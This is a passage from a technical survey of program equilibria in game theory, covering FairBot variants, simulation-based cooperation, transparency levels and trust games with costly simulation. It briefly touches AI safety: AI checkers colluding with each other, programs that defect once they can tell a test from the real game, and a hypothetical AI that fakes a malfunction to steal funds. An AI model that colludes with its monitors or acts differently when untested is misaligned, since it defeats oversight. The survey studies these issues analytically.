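FairBot must find a proof about its opponent's code, whereas epsilon-grounded FairBot only has to run that code on an input of its choice. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* gives the whole program in five lines of Python, and its author considers proving things about arbitrary programs beyond his skills. Cooper and colleagues add that it may be impossible to prove anything about what a large neural network will output, although running one is easy. However, epsilon-grounded FairBot has to wait for the code it runs to finish, so it never stops if that code loops forever. Bounded FairBot always stops.

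Both programs cooperate with CooperateBot and earn 2. Filan found this sad, but Oesterheld was less sure. A strategic player might pick a program at random from the series against which PrudentBot loses so many points. CooperateBot is the first program in that series, and each later one copies how its opponent treats the one before it. Anyone who meets CooperateBot might then be in a simulation that one of the later programs is running, so defecting would be a mistake.

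He also considers the problem hard to fix. Suppose we add PrudentBot's DefectBot test, so that a program that doesn't exit at random first runs its opponent against DefectBot and defects if the opponent cooperates. When two copies of this program play each other, either can fail the test, because each cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. At every call, the chain of simulations can end with a random exit, which leads to cooperation, or with a failed test, which leads to defection. These are almost equally likely, so each copy cooperates with probability only 1/(2 − ε), or 51% when ε is 0.05.

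Repeating the test helps. If the program runs its opponent against DefectBot three times and defects only if the opponent cooperates every time, two copies of the program cooperate with each other about 99.8% of the time. CooperateBot still cooperates in all three tests, so the program defects against it. But the DefectBot test is only a substitute for the question the player cares about, and Oesterheld calls such checks "a trick or some hacky thing".

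FairBot is unexploitable, but epsilon-grounded FairBot isn't, because it cooperates with defectors with probability ε. An opponent that understands the game has no reason to defect, since it would earn 1.1 instead of 2. Against opponents that defect regardless, epsilon-grounded FairBot loses at most ε on average.

### Three or more players

Tennenholtz's folk theorem covers games with any number of players, but his programs compare source code. Cooper and colleagues asked how many of the theorem's outcomes programs can sustain by running each other instead.

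With three players, the obvious program would run both opponents whenever it doesn't exit at random. If ε is 0.05, each run starts an average of 1.9 new runs, which leads to about 600 at the tenth level. The process eventually stops with probability ε/(1 − ε), or about 5%.

Simulating one randomly chosen opponent is sometimes enough to sustain cooperation. In a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma where each cooperator gives everyone 1 point and each defector keeps 2, full cooperation is an equilibrium for ε up to ⅓ if each program copies the opponent it simulates. This works because defection punishes everybody, so the programs don't need to identify who defected first.

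This does matter in another of their games. Players 2 and 3 can each either give all three players 3 points or keep 8. Player 1 can move 3 points from one of them to the other. If all cooperate, each gets 6. Suppose player 1's program runs player 2's program and gets Defect. Player 1 can't tell from this one simulation whom to fine, because player 2 may have defected unprovoked, or its program may have run player 3's, found a defection and responded to it.

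Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. Say ε is 0.05 and the sequence begins 0.62, 0.31, 0.88, 0.02.

1. Each program counts the numbers before the first one below ε. There are three, so it has three earlier rounds to simulate.
2. For the earliest round, it runs every program, including itself, on the sequence from 0.02 onwards. These runs have no earlier rounds, so they return an action immediately.
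3. For the next round it runs them all on the sequence from 0.88 onwards, and then from 0.31 onwards.
4. It now has a complete history of three rounds, and it chooses its action from that.

All the simulations stop at the same number, so they can't go more than three levels deep. A simulated program can't detect that it is in a simulation, just as players in a repeated game may not know which round is the last. For small ε, the number of runs still grows so fast that the average running time is infinite. But most of the runs are duplicates, so the average time becomes finite if the programs store their results.

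Cooper and colleagues prove a full folk theorem for simulation-based programs that share random numbers. For any number of players, these programs can sustain any payoffs that the players can reach together, as long as each player gets more than the others could hold it to.

This gives up some of the original program's robustness. The proof works only if everyone uses the same sequence and the same ε. If the values of ε differ, the programs still stop, but their play no longer corresponds to a repeated game. The programs also have to punish anyone who uses private random numbers, since these could hide a defection. When Filan objected that a player's private randomness shouldn't concern the others, Oesterheld accepted that the rule can be too strict, for instance in a game where a player must choose a password.

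The players might create the shared sequence themselves by each putting a random string of bits in their program. The programs would combine the strings and generate the sequence from the result. No player can bias the combination if the others choose at random. But a finite string allows only finitely many sequences, so there is a longest possible history. A program that recognised this history could conclude that no other program was simulating it, and defect. Cooper and colleagues hope that long strings would make this impractical to exploit, but they leave the question for later work.

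### When each player has its own random numbers

Without a shared sequence, the programs can follow the same procedure with private numbers, but they may disagree about what happened. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. If one defects while the others cooperate, the defector gets 14 and the others get nothing. A pirate can also hire a lawyer. Two lawyers can enforce a split of 9 pieces each, but one lawyer has no effect on a defector.

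With shared random numbers, full cooperation is an equilibrium, because any two pirates can limit the third's payoff to 9. With private random numbers, pirate 1 can do better by defecting with probability ¾. Its program bases the decision on a single random number that stays the same throughout each simulation. Each of the other pirates therefore simulates either a pirate who always cooperates or one who always defects, and detects the defection at most ¾ of the time.

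Their detections are also independent of each other, so the chance that both hire lawyers is only 9/16. Pirate 1 then averages 10.75 pieces. If the others respond by defecting, pirate 1 still gets about 10.66. Both amounts are more than the 10 pieces pirate 1 gets by cooperating.

Cooper and colleagues prove that no programs can sustain full cooperation in the pirates' case if they learn about each other only by running each other, have no shared randomness, and aren't allowed to punish by refusing to stop. Programs that compare source code can sustain it. It is still unknown exactly which outcomes simulation can reach.

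The difficulty disappears when each player's payoff is a sum of separate amounts, one for each player's action. Then only how often each player takes each action matters, not whether two players act together. In these games, the programs can sustain every outcome that gives each player more than its floor, even with private random numbers. In the game with the fines, which is one of these games, player 1 fines whoever defected first, and the other player stops cooperating. Someone who defects with probability q gains 5q and loses about 6q(1 − ε), so they lose more than they gain when ε is below ⅙.

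The Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 is another such game, because a player gets 1 point for its own defection and 2 for the other's cooperation. Using private randomness there does not reduce the set of outcomes that simulation can sustain. Simulation, like source-code comparison, can therefore sustain lopsided outcomes as well as fair ones.

In other games a player may need to simulate the same opponent several times. Suppose player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2, who receives double. Player 2 can return $4 or keep all $6. If player 1 runs player 2's program once and sends the money only if that run returns $4, player 2 can keep everything a quarter of the time and average $2.25, more than the $2 from always returning $4. If player 1 runs the program twice and requires both runs to return $4, keeping everything a quarter of the time earns player 2 only about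 $1.69, and player 2 does best by always returning $4. Player 1 can take two independent samples because player 2 submits a program that returns the money without simulating anyone.

### Simulators against provers

Two players who both want robust cooperation might submit different kinds of programs, one that simulates and one that proves. In a 2022 note, Oesterheld examined whether such programs cooperate with each other. FairBot and epsilon-grounded FairBot do. Let F be the statement that FairBot cooperates, and let E be the statement that epsilon-grounded FairBot cooperates whatever random numbers it draws.

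1. □E → F. This is FairBot's rule.
2. F → E. If FairBot cooperates, epsilon-grounded FairBot either exits at random and cooperates, or runs FairBot and copies its cooperation.
3. □E → E. This joins the two lines above.
4. E, by Löb's theorem.

FairBot therefore finds a proof of E and cooperates, and epsilon-grounded FairBot cooperates too. PA doesn't need a theory of probability for this. If ε is 1/16, the program can read four random bits and exit when all of them are 0, so a proof only has to cover two cases.

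The argument works because epsilon-grounded FairBot copies its opponent's move, so playing against it is much like playing against a copy of oneself. FairBot doesn't simulate its opponent, so there is no long chain of simulations. But epsilon-grounded FairBot has to run FairBot's entire proof search, so simulation doesn't avoid the computation that proof requires when the opponent is a prover. CIMCIC, which looks for a proof that its own cooperation implies its opponent's, needs only the second line of the argument, with CIMCIC in FairBot's place.

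PrudentBot and epsilon-grounded FairBot fail to cooperate. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent defects against DefectBot. Epsilon-grounded FairBot usually defects against DefectBot, but it cooperates with probability ε, so no sound proof system can prove that it always defects, and PrudentBot defects. Epsilon-grounded FairBot then also defects, because it simulates PrudentBot and copies its move, except when it cooperates at random.

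With ε at 0.05, the average payoffs against the programs discussed so far are:

| Opponent | Epsilon-grounded FairBot earns | Opponent earns |
|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2 | 2 |
| **DefectBot** | 0.95 | 1.10 |
| **CliqueBot** | 0.95 | 1.10 |
| **FairBot** | 2 | 2 |
| **PrudentBot** | 0.95 | 1.10 |
| **A copy of itself** | 2 | 2 |

PrudentBot and epsilon-grounded FairBot both cooperate with their own copies and with FairBot. They defect against each other, though neither gains from it, because each analyses the other in a way that the other's design doesn't allow for. PrudentBot's test counts any chance of cooperating with DefectBot as a sign of an exploitable program, but epsilon-grounded FairBot has that chance because of the random exit that lets its simulation stop. Epsilon-grounded FairBot's simulation returns only an action, so it can't distinguish PrudentBot's defection from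 DefectBot's or show that PrudentBot would have cooperated with a slightly different program.

Oesterheld fixes this by relaxing PrudentBot's test, so that it accepts an opponent if PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ, a threshold the programmer chooses. If θ is at most 1 − ε, epsilon-grounded FairBot passes. PrudentBot then applies the same rule to it as FairBot would, and the two cooperate. With this change, FairBot, CIMCIC, PrudentBot and epsilon-grounded FairBot all cooperate with one another. CliqueBot still defects against all four.

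The programmer must choose θ without knowing the opponent's ε. A PrudentBot with θ = 0.95 cooperates with a partner whose ε is 0.05 but defects against one whose ε is 0.1. A much lower threshold, such as θ = ½, seems better because PrudentBot would then accept every epsilon-grounded FairBot whose ε is low enough to make cooperation the best reply. CooperateBot would still fail the test, and PrudentBot would remain unexploitable.

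## How much must each agent see of the other?

So far, each program could read all of its opponent's code or run it any number of times. Suppose instead that Column's program gets only a glimpse of Row's, predicts Row's action from it, and plays the action it predicted. The prediction is right with probability q. How large must q be for Row to do better by cooperating?

If Row cooperates, Column cooperates with probability q, and Row's expected payoff is 2q. If Row defects, Column cooperates only by mistake, with probability 1 − q, and Row's expected payoff is 1 + 2(1 − q) = 3 − 2q. Cooperating is better for Row when 2q > 3 − 2q, which means q > ¾.

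For other payoffs, let c be what cooperating costs Row and b what Column's cooperation gives Row. By cooperating, Row raises the probability of Column's cooperation from 1 − q to q. This is worth b(2q − 1), so cooperating pays when

q > ½ + c/(2b)

Here c = 1 and b = 2, which gives 75%. If Column's two kinds of mistake aren't equally likely, Column's probability of cooperating has to be higher when Row cooperates than when Row defects, by more than c/b, which is ½ here. For epsilon-grounded FairBot the difference is 1 − ε, which is why ε had to stay below ½.

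The threshold can be much lower. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box if it predicts that you will take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty. You then take either the closed box alone or both it and an open box that holds $1,000. Leaving the open box costs you $1,000 and the predictor's "cooperation" is worth $1,000,000, so q only has to exceed 50.05%. *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* gives the same figure for a player who values every dollar equally. Soares adds that the predictor's action must depend at least slightly on yours. If it fills the closed box whatever it expects you to do, you should take both boxes.

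Robert Nozick introduced Newcomb's problem to decision theory in 1969, and in the 1970s Steven Brams and David Lewis pointed out that it closely resembles a Prisoner's Dilemma against a similar opponent. Philosophers still disagree about it, because when you choose, the money is already either in the box or not. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, note that the dispute doesn't arise for players who submit programs. They choose before anyone reads the program, so their choice can affect what the reader finds.

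### Gauthier's translucent agents

An earlier version of this threshold appears in moral philosophy, in David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986), which compares two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser chooses whichever action gives it the most utility, so it defects. A constrained maximiser cooperates with players it believes are constrained maximisers and defects against the rest. As MacIntosh summarises the argument in *Two Gauthiers?*, acquiring the constrained disposition is rational because it brings the highest utility practically attainable in dealings with others who have it. Gauthier assumed only that people are translucent, meaning that others can judge their disposition better than by guessing but not with certainty.

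How translucent agents must be depends on the makeup of the population. Suppose a share r of the population are constrained maximisers, and each player independently judges every other player correctly with probability q.

- Two constrained maximisers each cooperate with probability q, so each expects (1 − q) + 2q = 1 + q.
- A constrained maximiser cooperates with a straightforward one by mistake, with probability 1 − q. It expects q, and the straightforward maximiser expects 3 − 2q.
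- Two straightforward maximisers get 1 each.

On average, a constrained maximiser earns q + r and a straightforward maximiser earns 1 + 2r(1 − q), so the constrained maximiser earns more when q > (1 + r)/(1 + 2r).

| Share of constrained maximisers | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 67% |
| 50% | 75% |
| 10% | 92% |
| 1% | 99% |

The first figure is below 75% because a constrained maximiser sometimes defects against another constrained maximiser by mistake, and so doesn't always give up the extra payoff from defecting.

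Franssen's *Constrained maximization reconsidered* (1994) refined Gauthier's argument by allowing for accidental exploitation, as this calculation does, and by examining which degrees of translucency are possible. Franssen still found the argument defective as an account of strategic choice, since it arguably applies only to a single actor who joins a population of simple rule-followers. The table has the same limitation because it takes r as given, whereas r depends on what everyone chooses if everyone is choosing a disposition. If everyone else is a straightforward maximiser, a constrained maximiser gains nothing even from perfect accuracy.

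### Programs that receive a belief

Duclaux and colleagues bring partial knowledge into program games. Both players know a fixed list of programs, called the library, and each submits one program from it. Each program receives a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's code. The belief gives every program in the library a probability of being the opponent. A rule called the transparency map determines which belief a program receives for each possible opponent.

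If the map always gives the true program probability 1, this is the ordinary program game. If every opponent produces the same belief, a program gets no information about its opponent, so choosing a program amounts to choosing an action. Many real cases lie in between, such as software that outsiders can query but whose code they can't read. Duclaux and colleagues treat the map as something a designer controls. They are concerned with AI systems that are supposed to check each other, where mutual cooperation would be collusion that the designer would want to prevent.

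A program written to read full source code also needs a rule for acting on a belief about its opponent. Duclaux and colleagues give it a caution level α between 0 and 1. The program adds up the probabilities of all the programs in the library that it would cooperate with if it were certain of facing them, and it cooperates if the total is at least α.

This rule makes bounded FairBot exploitable. Suppose α is 0.8 and FairBot, facing DefectBot, forms a belief that gives 85% to FairBot and 15% to DefectBot. FairBot cooperates and gets 0. It can also lose when its belief favors the right program. Its proof shows what the opponent would do if it were certain it faced FairBot, but the real opponent has only a belief and may defect.

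### Changes that the other player can't detect

At what point does partial knowledge become too little? Duclaux and colleagues prove a sufficient condition. A player has *undetectable deviations* if, whatever program they submit and whatever belief it receives, they could replace it with a program that takes any action they like on that belief while giving the opponent exactly the same belief as before. If both players have undetectable deviations, the only outcomes of program equilibria without randomisation are the Nash equilibria of the original game, again without randomisation. The proof is short:

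1. Take any program equilibrium, and say that Row's program plays action A and Column's plays B.
2. Let X be Row's best action against B in the original game.
3. Row can switch to a program that plays X and produces the same belief as the old one. Row's new program still receives the same belief about Column, because Column's program hasn't changed.
4. Column's program receives the same input as before, so it still plays B.
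5. Row's switch therefore earns the payoff of X against B. Since Row can't gain by switching in an equilibrium, A must already be as good as X.
6. The same argument applies to Column. So A and B are best replies to each other, which makes them a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

Two programs that always play the actions of a Nash equilibrium are a program equilibrium whatever they learn about each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such equilibrium is mutual defection. In the earlier calculation, Column's probability of cooperating is then the same whether Row cooperates or defects, so the gap is zero and no value of b is large enough.

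For Row to have undetectable deviations, the library must contain, for every program Row might submit, one program that looks the same to Column and cooperates, and another that looks the same and defects. With eight programs, Column could therefore receive at most four different beliefs. If every program produces a different belief, no player has undetectable deviations.

Testing a program from outside nearly meets the condition, but if Column only checks what Row's program does on a set of test inputs, Row can change what the program does on every other input. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that tests deter defection only if the program can't distinguish the real game from a test.

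*Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* gives an informal example of the same problem. An agent hides a password in a part of its mind that you can't follow. It cooperates with players who understand it well enough to state the password, and defects against you. You can't tell from the parts you can see whether it will cooperate with you, and the same difficulty arises when you trade with an agent you can't read.

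### Eight programs with full transparency

The theorem covers the case where players see too little, but doesn't say how much is enough. Duclaux and colleagues studied this with a library of eight programs. Four of them are CooperateBot, DefectBot, bounded FairBot and CUPOD. The other four run their opponent against simple programs:

| Program | Rule |
|---|---|
| **TitForTatBot** | Does to its opponent what the opponent does to CooperateBot |
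| **DBot** | Does the opposite of what its opponent does to DefectBot |
| **OBot** | Cooperates only if its opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot |
| **EBot** | Defects if its opponent cooperates with DefectBot; otherwise cooperates if the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot or with a program that copies its opponent |

The payoffs were 3 for defecting against a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −1 for cooperating with a defector. These favour cooperation more than the usual 3, 2, 1 and 0. Here c is still 1 but b is 3, so the accuracy threshold falls from 75% to 67%.

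With full transparency, and with players allowed to choose their programs at random, the equilibria fall into three groups:

- In the first, both players always cooperate and earn 2. Both give bounded FairBot a probability of at least 1/9, and the rest can go to CooperateBot and TitForTatBot within limits.
- The second contains a single equilibrium. Each player picks CooperateBot with probability 1/2, OBot with 1/3 and EBot with 1/6. Both cooperate 11/18 of the time, and each earns 1.5 on average.
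- In the third, both always defect and earn 0. They choose DefectBot, or mix it with up to 1/3 OBot.

FairBot is the only program that appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium, because it deters exploitation. Suppose Column picks CooperateBot with probability 2/3 and FairBot with probability 1/3. If Row plays DefectBot, it earns 3 against CooperateBot and 0 against FairBot, an average of 2, which is the same as it earns by cooperating. If Column picked CooperateBot any more often, Row would switch to DefectBot.

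Duclaux and colleagues used replicator dynamics, a standard model from evolutionary game theory, to see which group a population would reach. Programs meet at random, and each program's share of the population grows at a rate equal to its average payoff minus the population's average. They started 1,000 populations with random shares of the eight programs. All 1,000 reached full cooperation, though mutual defection was also an equilibrium. FairBot remained in every population, with a final share between 15% and 100%. CooperateBot and TitForTatBot both remained with it in 955 of them.

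### Can FairBots drift into defection?

This result seems to contradict a reader's objection to the work of Barasz and colleagues. In a population of FairBots, a CooperateBot earns 2 like everyone else, so nothing stops CooperateBots from spreading by chance. Once there are enough of them, DefectBots can invade by exploiting them. The reader expected such a population to end in mutual defection. A population of CliqueBots doesn't have this problem, since any program that differs from the rest gets at most 1.

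The experiment supports the first half of the objection, because CooperateBots survived in 962 of the 1,000 populations. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, a DefectBot that joins a mix of FairBots and CooperateBots earns more than 2 on average when CooperateBots make up more than half the population.

The second half is weaker. When DefectBots arrive, CooperateBots get 0 against them and FairBots get 1, so the CooperateBots decline first. As they disappear, the DefectBots lose the higher payoff they got from exploiting them and get 1 against everybody. The remaining FairBots also get 1 against DefectBots, but 2 against each other, so they start to spread again. The reader called an equilibrium stable only if a player who deviates slightly from it does strictly worse. By that definition, the equilibrium in which both players submit DefectBot is not stable, because a player who sometimes submits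 FairBot instead still gets 1.

PrudentBots slow the decline but don't prevent it. FairBots can spread among them by chance, because both earn 2. But a CooperateBot earns 0 from each PrudentBot, so it does worse than the others until the PrudentBots have almost disappeared.

But the simulations don't refute the objection either, because replicator dynamics has no mutation and no chance events. Once every surviving program earns 2, the shares stop changing, so CooperateBots can't drift past the danger point. A program that starts with a positive share also never dies out completely, while a real population could lose its last FairBot during a wave of defection. Recovery can also be very slow, because rare FairBots seldom meet. When Duclaux and colleagues added two programs to the library, including one that cooperates with everything except bounded FairBot, 97.5% of the 1,000 populations reached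 full cooperation, but 23 were still defecting when the longest runs ended. How much of the time a population with mutation would cooperate is still an open question.

### Reducing the transparency

Duclaux and colleagues then reduced what the eight programs learn about each other. In their beliefs, the true program always gets the most weight, and every other program gets less the further it is from the true one. A program at distance d gets weight in proportion to e^(−d/T), where a higher "temperature" T spreads the belief more widely. They measured distance in two ways:

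- **Behavioural:** the number of programs in the library against which the two programs act differently.
- **Syntactic:** the number of edits needed to turn one program's code structure into the other's, relative to the size of the larger.

A signal drawn from such a belief removes, on average, a fraction t of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity, and t is called the transparency level. If the opponent is equally likely to be any of eight programs, the uncertainty is three bits. On average, all three bits remain at t = 0, one and a half remain at t = 0.5, and none remain at t = 1.

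For each caution level there was a transparency level at which a fully cooperative equilibrium first appeared. It remained available at every higher level tested:

| Caution α | Threshold, behavioural | Threshold, syntactic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

With behavioural signals and caution 0.8, every equilibrium at t = 0.47 is mutual defection, but at t = 0.48 full cooperation is possible, and every simulated population reached it. The same jump occurred at the other thresholds. Below the thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges of behavioural transparency where they kept cycling and both players cooperated about 20% of the time.

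The low threshold at caution 0.5 follows from the distance formula and the programs' outcomes. When bounded FairBot meets its copy at a transparency of about 0.14, it assigns the copy a probability of only 31%, TitForTatBot 14% and CooperateBot 5%. It would cooperate with all three, and their probabilities add up to the required 50%. FairBot can therefore cooperate without identifying the program it faces, as long as it would cooperate with the likely candidates.

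At caution 0.8, TitForTatBot becomes a safe choice before FairBot does. With full transparency, OBot exploits TitForTatBot. Near t = 0.47, OBot looks so much like DefectBot that TitForTatBot assigns a probability of only about 75% to programs it would cooperate with, so it defects. The only remaining exploiter is bounded FairBot, which defects against a cooperating TitForTatBot as long as FairBot assigns less than 80% to programs it would cooperate with. Slightly above t = 0.47, FairBot's total passes 80% and it cooperates. At that point, no program in the library gains by entering a population of TitForTatBots.

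At caution 1, a program cooperates only if it would cooperate with every candidate that has a nonzero probability. Below full transparency, the formula always gives DefectBot a nonzero probability, so FairBot defects even against a copy of itself.

These thresholds depend heavily on the caution rule. In both families of signals, each of the eight programs produces a different belief as soon as t is above 0, and the most probable program in that belief is always the true one. A program that acted only on the most probable candidate would therefore identify its opponent every time. So no program has undetectable deviations at these levels, and the theorem doesn't explain the defection below the thresholds. The programs defect there because the caution rule requires more certainty than the belief gives them.

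The thresholds also depend on the library Duclaux and colleagues chose, which doesn't include PrudentBot. These thresholds don't prove that more transparency always makes more cooperation possible.

Bounded FairBot's matches with DBot and EBot are undecided because they depend on whether a proof that a search failed fits within the budget. The results above assume that it doesn't. If it does, 95.9% of populations still reach full cooperation at full transparency, and the other 41 are still defecting at the end of the longest runs. High transparency still leads to cooperation, but there is no longer a single threshold. At the higher caution levels, cooperative equilibria also appear in some ranges of low transparency, with ranges in between where there are none.

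### Seeing only how similar the players are

A program can cooperate without even a belief about its opponent's identity. In the game that Oesterheld and colleagues study, each program receives only a single number that measures how different the two programs are. A mediator might supply the number, or the players might learn that their programs came from the same code base.

In their simplest example, each player submits only a threshold, and the program cooperates if the difference it observes is no larger than this threshold. The observed difference is the distance between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each program. If Row submits ½ and Column submits ¾, the distance is ¼. Row then cooperates if its noise is at most ¼, which happens 25% of the time, and Column cooperates if its noise is at most ½, which happens 50% of the time.

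If both submit 1, both always cooperate. Suppose Row lowers its threshold by a small amount δ. This makes Row stricter and also increases the distance, so Row defects with probability 2δ. Only the increase in distance affects Column, which defects with probability δ. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, Row gains 1 × 2δ from its own defections and loses 2 × δ from Column's, so it breaks even. Column's cooperation falls half as fast as Row's, which matches the ratio c/b = ½ from the start of this section. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, b is 3, so Row loses by lowering its threshold.

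Two programs that always defect are also very similar, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium. Similarity supports cooperation only if both programs cooperate with programs like themselves. CliqueBot is an extreme case because it cooperates only with programs whose text is identical to its own.

Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a folk theorem. With a suitably chosen measure of difference, a single number can sustain every outcome that gives each player more than its floor, just as full source code can. But the lopsided outcomes need strange measures. For Row to always cooperate while Column cooperates two-thirds of the time, the measure in their proof must score the two players' different programs as identical and Row's program as different from its own copy.

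More natural measures rule out such outcomes. They treat the players alike, rate no program as closer to yours than a copy of yours, and let a player look as different as possible while playing any strategy. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs, and in other symmetric games where the effects of the two actions simply add up, the players then earn equal payoffs in any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both. Otherwise, the player earning less could do better by submitting a copy of the other's program. Full source code allows equilibria with unequal payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so in this respect the players are better off seeing less.

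Finding the cooperative equilibrium is harder. Oesterheld and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks on a more complex Prisoner's Dilemma, in which full cooperation gives each player −1 and full defection −5. They trained each network in turn against the other. All 26 runs from a random start essentially ended in mutual defection. This is because the rule "cooperate if we are similar" helps a network only if its opponent already follows a similar rule. Against any other opponent, defecting is the best reply, so neither network benefits from learning the rule first.

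In another 28 runs, each network first trained separately to do well against both its own copy and randomly generated opponents. After this training, the networks cooperated almost fully. When they then trained against each other, they quickly unlearned some of that cooperation, and 26 of the 28 pairs settled on partial cooperation. The average payoff over all 28 runs was −2.77, and the two players' payoffs differed by only 0.04 on average.

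## When only one side can model the other

In that experiment, the two networks in each pair were equally well informed. Suppose instead that Column reads Row's program but Row learns nothing about Column's. Row's move then can't depend on what Column would do, so to Column, Row's program is a CooperateBot, a DefectBot, or a program that cooperates or defects at random.

Column can read Row perfectly, but nothing Column does changes Row's action, so the dominance argument applies again and Column defects. Row then does best with DefectBot, and both players get a payoff of 1.

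Column loses from this as well. If Row could see that Column had submitted FairBot, Row would submit CooperateBot and both would get 2. But Row can't see it. If Row cooperated on trust, Column would gain a point by switching from FairBot to DefectBot, and Row's program would go on cooperating.

A player who receives the other's code but can't work out what it does is hardly better off than one who never sees it. It can base its action on superficial features of the text, but a defector can copy those. The problem of undetectable deviations therefore returns, but only for the player who can't understand the other's code.

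### Which side has to do the modelling

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, either player can end up with 0, and each gains by defecting unless the other would respond to it. So each player's cooperation has to depend on the other's, and both have to model each other to some extent.

*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a device that would let two AI agents watch a simulation of themselves playing a single Prisoner's Dilemma before they play it. If the simulated agents have no such device, an agent that has watched a simulation knows that it is real and that nobody will respond to its move, so it still defects. In the recursive version, the simulated agents have the device too, and so do the agents in their simulations. An agent then can't tell which level it is on, and agents one level up may see it defect.

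In many exchanges, only one side is at risk. A lender can lose the loan, but the borrower has nothing to fear from the lender. In such a trust game, it is enough for the side at risk to be able to predict the other. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies what happens when this prediction costs money.

In their example Alice has $100,000 in savings and could let a company called Bobble manage it with an AI assistant. If Bobble's AI cooperates, it earns a profit of $50,000, which they split. If it defects, it pretends to malfunction and takes all $150,000. Bobble shares some of the source code, so Alice can also pay a programmer $7,000 to simulate the AI and learn what it will do. She then trusts it only if it will cooperate. In thousands of dollars, with Alice's payoff first:

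| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts blindly** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Alice simulates first** | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

Without the last row, Alice trusts Bobble only if the chance of theft is at most 20%. But if she trusts Bobble, Bobble earns 150 by stealing and 25 by cooperating. So Alice walks out and both get nothing.

Simulation helps, though it doesn't produce reliable honesty. If Bobble always cooperated, Alice would save the fee and trust it blindly, and then Bobble would gain by stealing. In equilibrium both sides randomise:

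- Bobble defects 7% of the time. Alice's information then saves her $100,000 in 7% of cases, which is worth exactly the $7,000 that it costs.
- Alice simulates with probability 5/6 and trusts blindly with probability 1/6. A thief then gets 150 one time in six, an average of 25, which is what Bobble gets by cooperating.

Alice averages $16,250 and Bobble $25,000. A theft succeeds in about 1.2% of games.

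### What the price of looking changes

One might expect Alice to simulate more often when simulation gets cheaper. She doesn't, because her rate only has to keep Bobble from preferring theft, and Bobble's payoffs don't include her fee. Bobble's rate of defection adjusts instead:

| Cost of simulating | Bobble defects | Alice simulates | Alice's average | Bobble's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **$1,000** | 1% | 5/6 | $23,750 | $25,000 |
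| **$7,000** | 7% | 5/6 | $16,250 | $25,000 |
| **$15,000** | 15% | 5/6 | $6,250 | $25,000 |
| **Above $20,000** | At least 20% | Never | 0 | 0 |

Bobble therefore has a reason to bring the cost below $20,000 but gains nothing from making its code any easier to read than that.

The bad equilibrium survives too. With a fee of $7,000, if Bobble defects at least 72% of the time, Alice does best to walk out without simulating Bobble, who then has no reason to change. This equilibrium disappears only if someone pays Alice to simulate, in which case she always does and Bobble always cooperates.

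Kovařík and colleagues prove that in every "generalised trust game", apart from some with ties in the payoffs, simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both players, provided that simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount. A generalised trust game is one where both players would do better than in any ordinary equilibrium if the simulated player could visibly commit to an action. The Prisoner's Dilemma isn't one, because Row would defect even if Column committed to cooperating. Row would also never give up any payoff to simulate Column, since defecting is the best reply to anything Row could learn.

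They also point out that Parfit's hitchhiker, a puzzle in decision theory, is close to this game. A driver finds someone stranded in the desert and gives them a lift only if the driver predicts that they will pay once they reach town. In the puzzle the driver always makes a prediction, so the hitchhiker should be someone who pays. A driver who had to spend effort on the prediction would sometimes skip it, as Alice does, and some hitchhikers would then get a lift without paying.

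Outside trust games, the ability to simulate another player can do harm. In one example, two people can start a business that would earn them 100 each, and one of them would protect their share with a four-letter password. The other has almost no chance of guessing it, and a wrong guess leads to jail. But a partner who could cheaply simulate the password's owner would learn the password and steal the money. The owner foresees this and refuses to start the business, so both miss out on 100.

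The simulator can also be the only one who loses. Take a game with these payoffs, the simulator's first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Left is better for the other player whatever the simulator does, so the other player chooses Left, and the simulator replies with Down and gets 2. But if the other player knows it is being simulated, it can choose Right. The simulator's best reply is then Up, which gives the simulator 1 and the other player 2. Being readable lets a player commit to a move, and that can leave the simulator worse off.

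### When the simulated side can randomise

So far we have assumed that Alice learns exactly what the AI will do, even if it decides by a coin toss. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and lets Alice learn only the probability of each action. In its trust game, cooperation gives each player 20, theft gives Alice −100 and the other player, Bob, 100, and simulating Bob lowers Alice's payoff by 2.

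Suppose Bob's robot always cooperates. Bob could replace it with one that cooperates 99% of the time, and Alice, having looked, would still trust it. He could keep lowering the rate to just above 83.3%, where Alice barely gains from trusting. At 84%, she expects 0.8 from trusting, less than the 2 she gave up to look. She therefore has no reason to look, and she walks out, as she does in the game without simulation. Kovařík and colleagues show that this kind of simulation never helps both players if the simulated player sees the simulator's move before acting.

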